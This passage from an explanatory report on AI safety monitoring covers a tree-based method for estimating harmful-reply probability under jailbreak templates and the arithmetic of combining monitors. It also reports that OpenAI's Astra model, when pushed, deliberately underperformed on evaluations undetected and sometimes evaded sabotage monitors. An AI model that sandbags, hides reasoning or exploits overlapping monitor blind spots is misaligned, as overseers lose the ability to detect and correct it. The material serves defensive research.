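All these monitors check what a model does on one occasion. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same request can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate how likely the harmful answer is with a method they call bounded continuation analysis:

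1. Take the most likely first tokens of the reply, until they cover a share α of the probability or there are k of them.
2. Do the same after each of those tokens, and continue until every branch is L tokens long.
3. Have a language model judge whether the text at the end of each branch is harmful. Give harmful endings the value 1 and safe ones 0.
4. Work backwards. The value of each earlier point is the sum, over the tokens kept there, of the token's probability times the value of the point it leads to.

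The value at the start is the probability of reaching a harmful ending within the tree. Here is an invented example with two steps, which gives the same total as the paper's own illustration:

| First token | Second token | Probability of both | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (0.7) | "cannot" (0.9) | 0.63 | Safe |
| "I" (0.7) | "can" (0.1) | 0.07 | Harmful |
| "Sure" (0.3) | "here" (0.7) | 0.21 | Harmful |
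| "Sure" (0.3) | "but" (0.3) | 0.09 | Safe |

A model that always chose the most likely token would write "I cannot" and appear safe. The value is 0.1 after "I" and 0.7 after "Sure". The model starts with "I" with probability 0.7 and "Sure" with probability 0.3, so the value at the start is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 100 harmful requests and four models. None of the models gave a harmful answer when it always chose the most likely token. The table shows the harmful probability for the plain requests and for the worst of 18 jailbreak templates. The last column gives the share of a 30-request subset for which at least one template produced a harmful reply under ordinary sampling.

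| Model | Plain request | Worst template | Ever harmful in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Mistral's refusals were much less secure than they looked, although the Qwen models did worse under jailbreaks. To check the estimates, the researchers sampled 100 replies for each of 540 request-template combinations and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher estimates tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73.

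The reported settings were α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, so each tree has at most 256 endings, each eight tokens long. Eight tokens are too few to contain working instructions for a weapon, so the judge mostly rates how a reply begins, and the model could still go on to refuse or give a useless answer. The tree also keeps only the two most likely tokens at each step, so it can miss harmful replies that start with an unlikely word.

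Ordinary sampling would find much of the same risk. If a request has a 0.211 probability of producing a harmful reply, ten sampled replies would include at least one harmful reply about 90% of the time. Unlike sampling, the tree gives the same result every time, but it may have dropped the branches that lead to very rare outputs, for which an exact figure would be most useful.

A developer could still use the method to test a block by computing the harmful probability for the same requests before and after adding it. If the most likely reply became a refusal but the harmful probability hardly fell, the block would have changed little except the reply that people usually see. A low harmful probability would not rule out routes that only a different prompt activates, as the jump from 0.004 to 0.907 in Qwen2.5-7B shows.

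### Reading a model's written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a monitor can read that reasoning too. This is valuable for agents, which use tools over many steps and may do harm through actions that each look ordinary on their own. But reading the reasoning can reveal only the routes that leave evidence in it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes avoided detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages inside unrelated text.

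OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the decline in monitorability does not seem to be limited to those tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical report on the model, as also describing a decrease on the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same document as calling the decrease "substantial".

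OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company, which it says takes significant computing power, and accepts that it needs ways to audit models other than reading their written reasoning. Future designs may make the need for such methods more urgent. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

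### Combining monitors

Every kind of monitor misses some harmful outputs, so developers can use several and stop a reply when any of them raises an alarm. As with several blocks, the benefit depends on how much the monitors' misses overlap. Three monitors that each miss 20% of harmful outputs together miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of them if their misses are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same ones.

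False alarms add up across monitors. If three monitors each independently flag 1% of harmless exchanges, at least one monitor will flag 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97% of them. If 100 in every million exchanges were harmful, the three monitors would wrongly flag about 29,700 exchanges per million and catch at most about 99 harmful ones. For comparison, Anthropic's system flags about 500 exchanges per million.

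A developer who could accept a total false-positive rate of only 1% would have to limit each of three monitors to about a third of a percent, and stricter thresholds catch fewer harmful cases. If this raised each monitor's miss rate from 20% to 30%, three independent monitors would together miss 2.7% of harmful cases. Three monitors that all miss the same cases would miss 30%, more than the 20% that one monitor would miss at its original threshold.

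If a system instead acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, false alarms become rarer, but the system misses whatever either monitor misses. Two independent monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 1 − 0.8² = 36%. A low-compute first stage therefore has to miss very few attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their probe-free staged system to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant sending about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

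In Mishra and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful requests overall but only 19% of those that the models had answered, so it tended to miss the same requests that the models failed to refuse. Adding it to the models' refusals would raise the share caught from 32% to about 59% if the misses were independent, but only to about 45% with the measured overlap. Both estimates are approximate because they use medians across models and the phrase search that undercounts refusals.

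The overlap was worst for harmful requests that came with a justification. Of 750 such requests, Qwen3-8B answered 568 that went undetected by both Latent Guard, at either position, and Llama Guard 3. Gemma-3-12B answered 411 undetected requests, and Llama-3-8B answered 366. The same persuasive framing got past Llama Guard 3 even though it is a separate model with its own training. Miss rates measured one monitor at a time cannot show this overlap, so a developer has to run all the monitors on the same attacks and count the harmful outputs that none of them catch.
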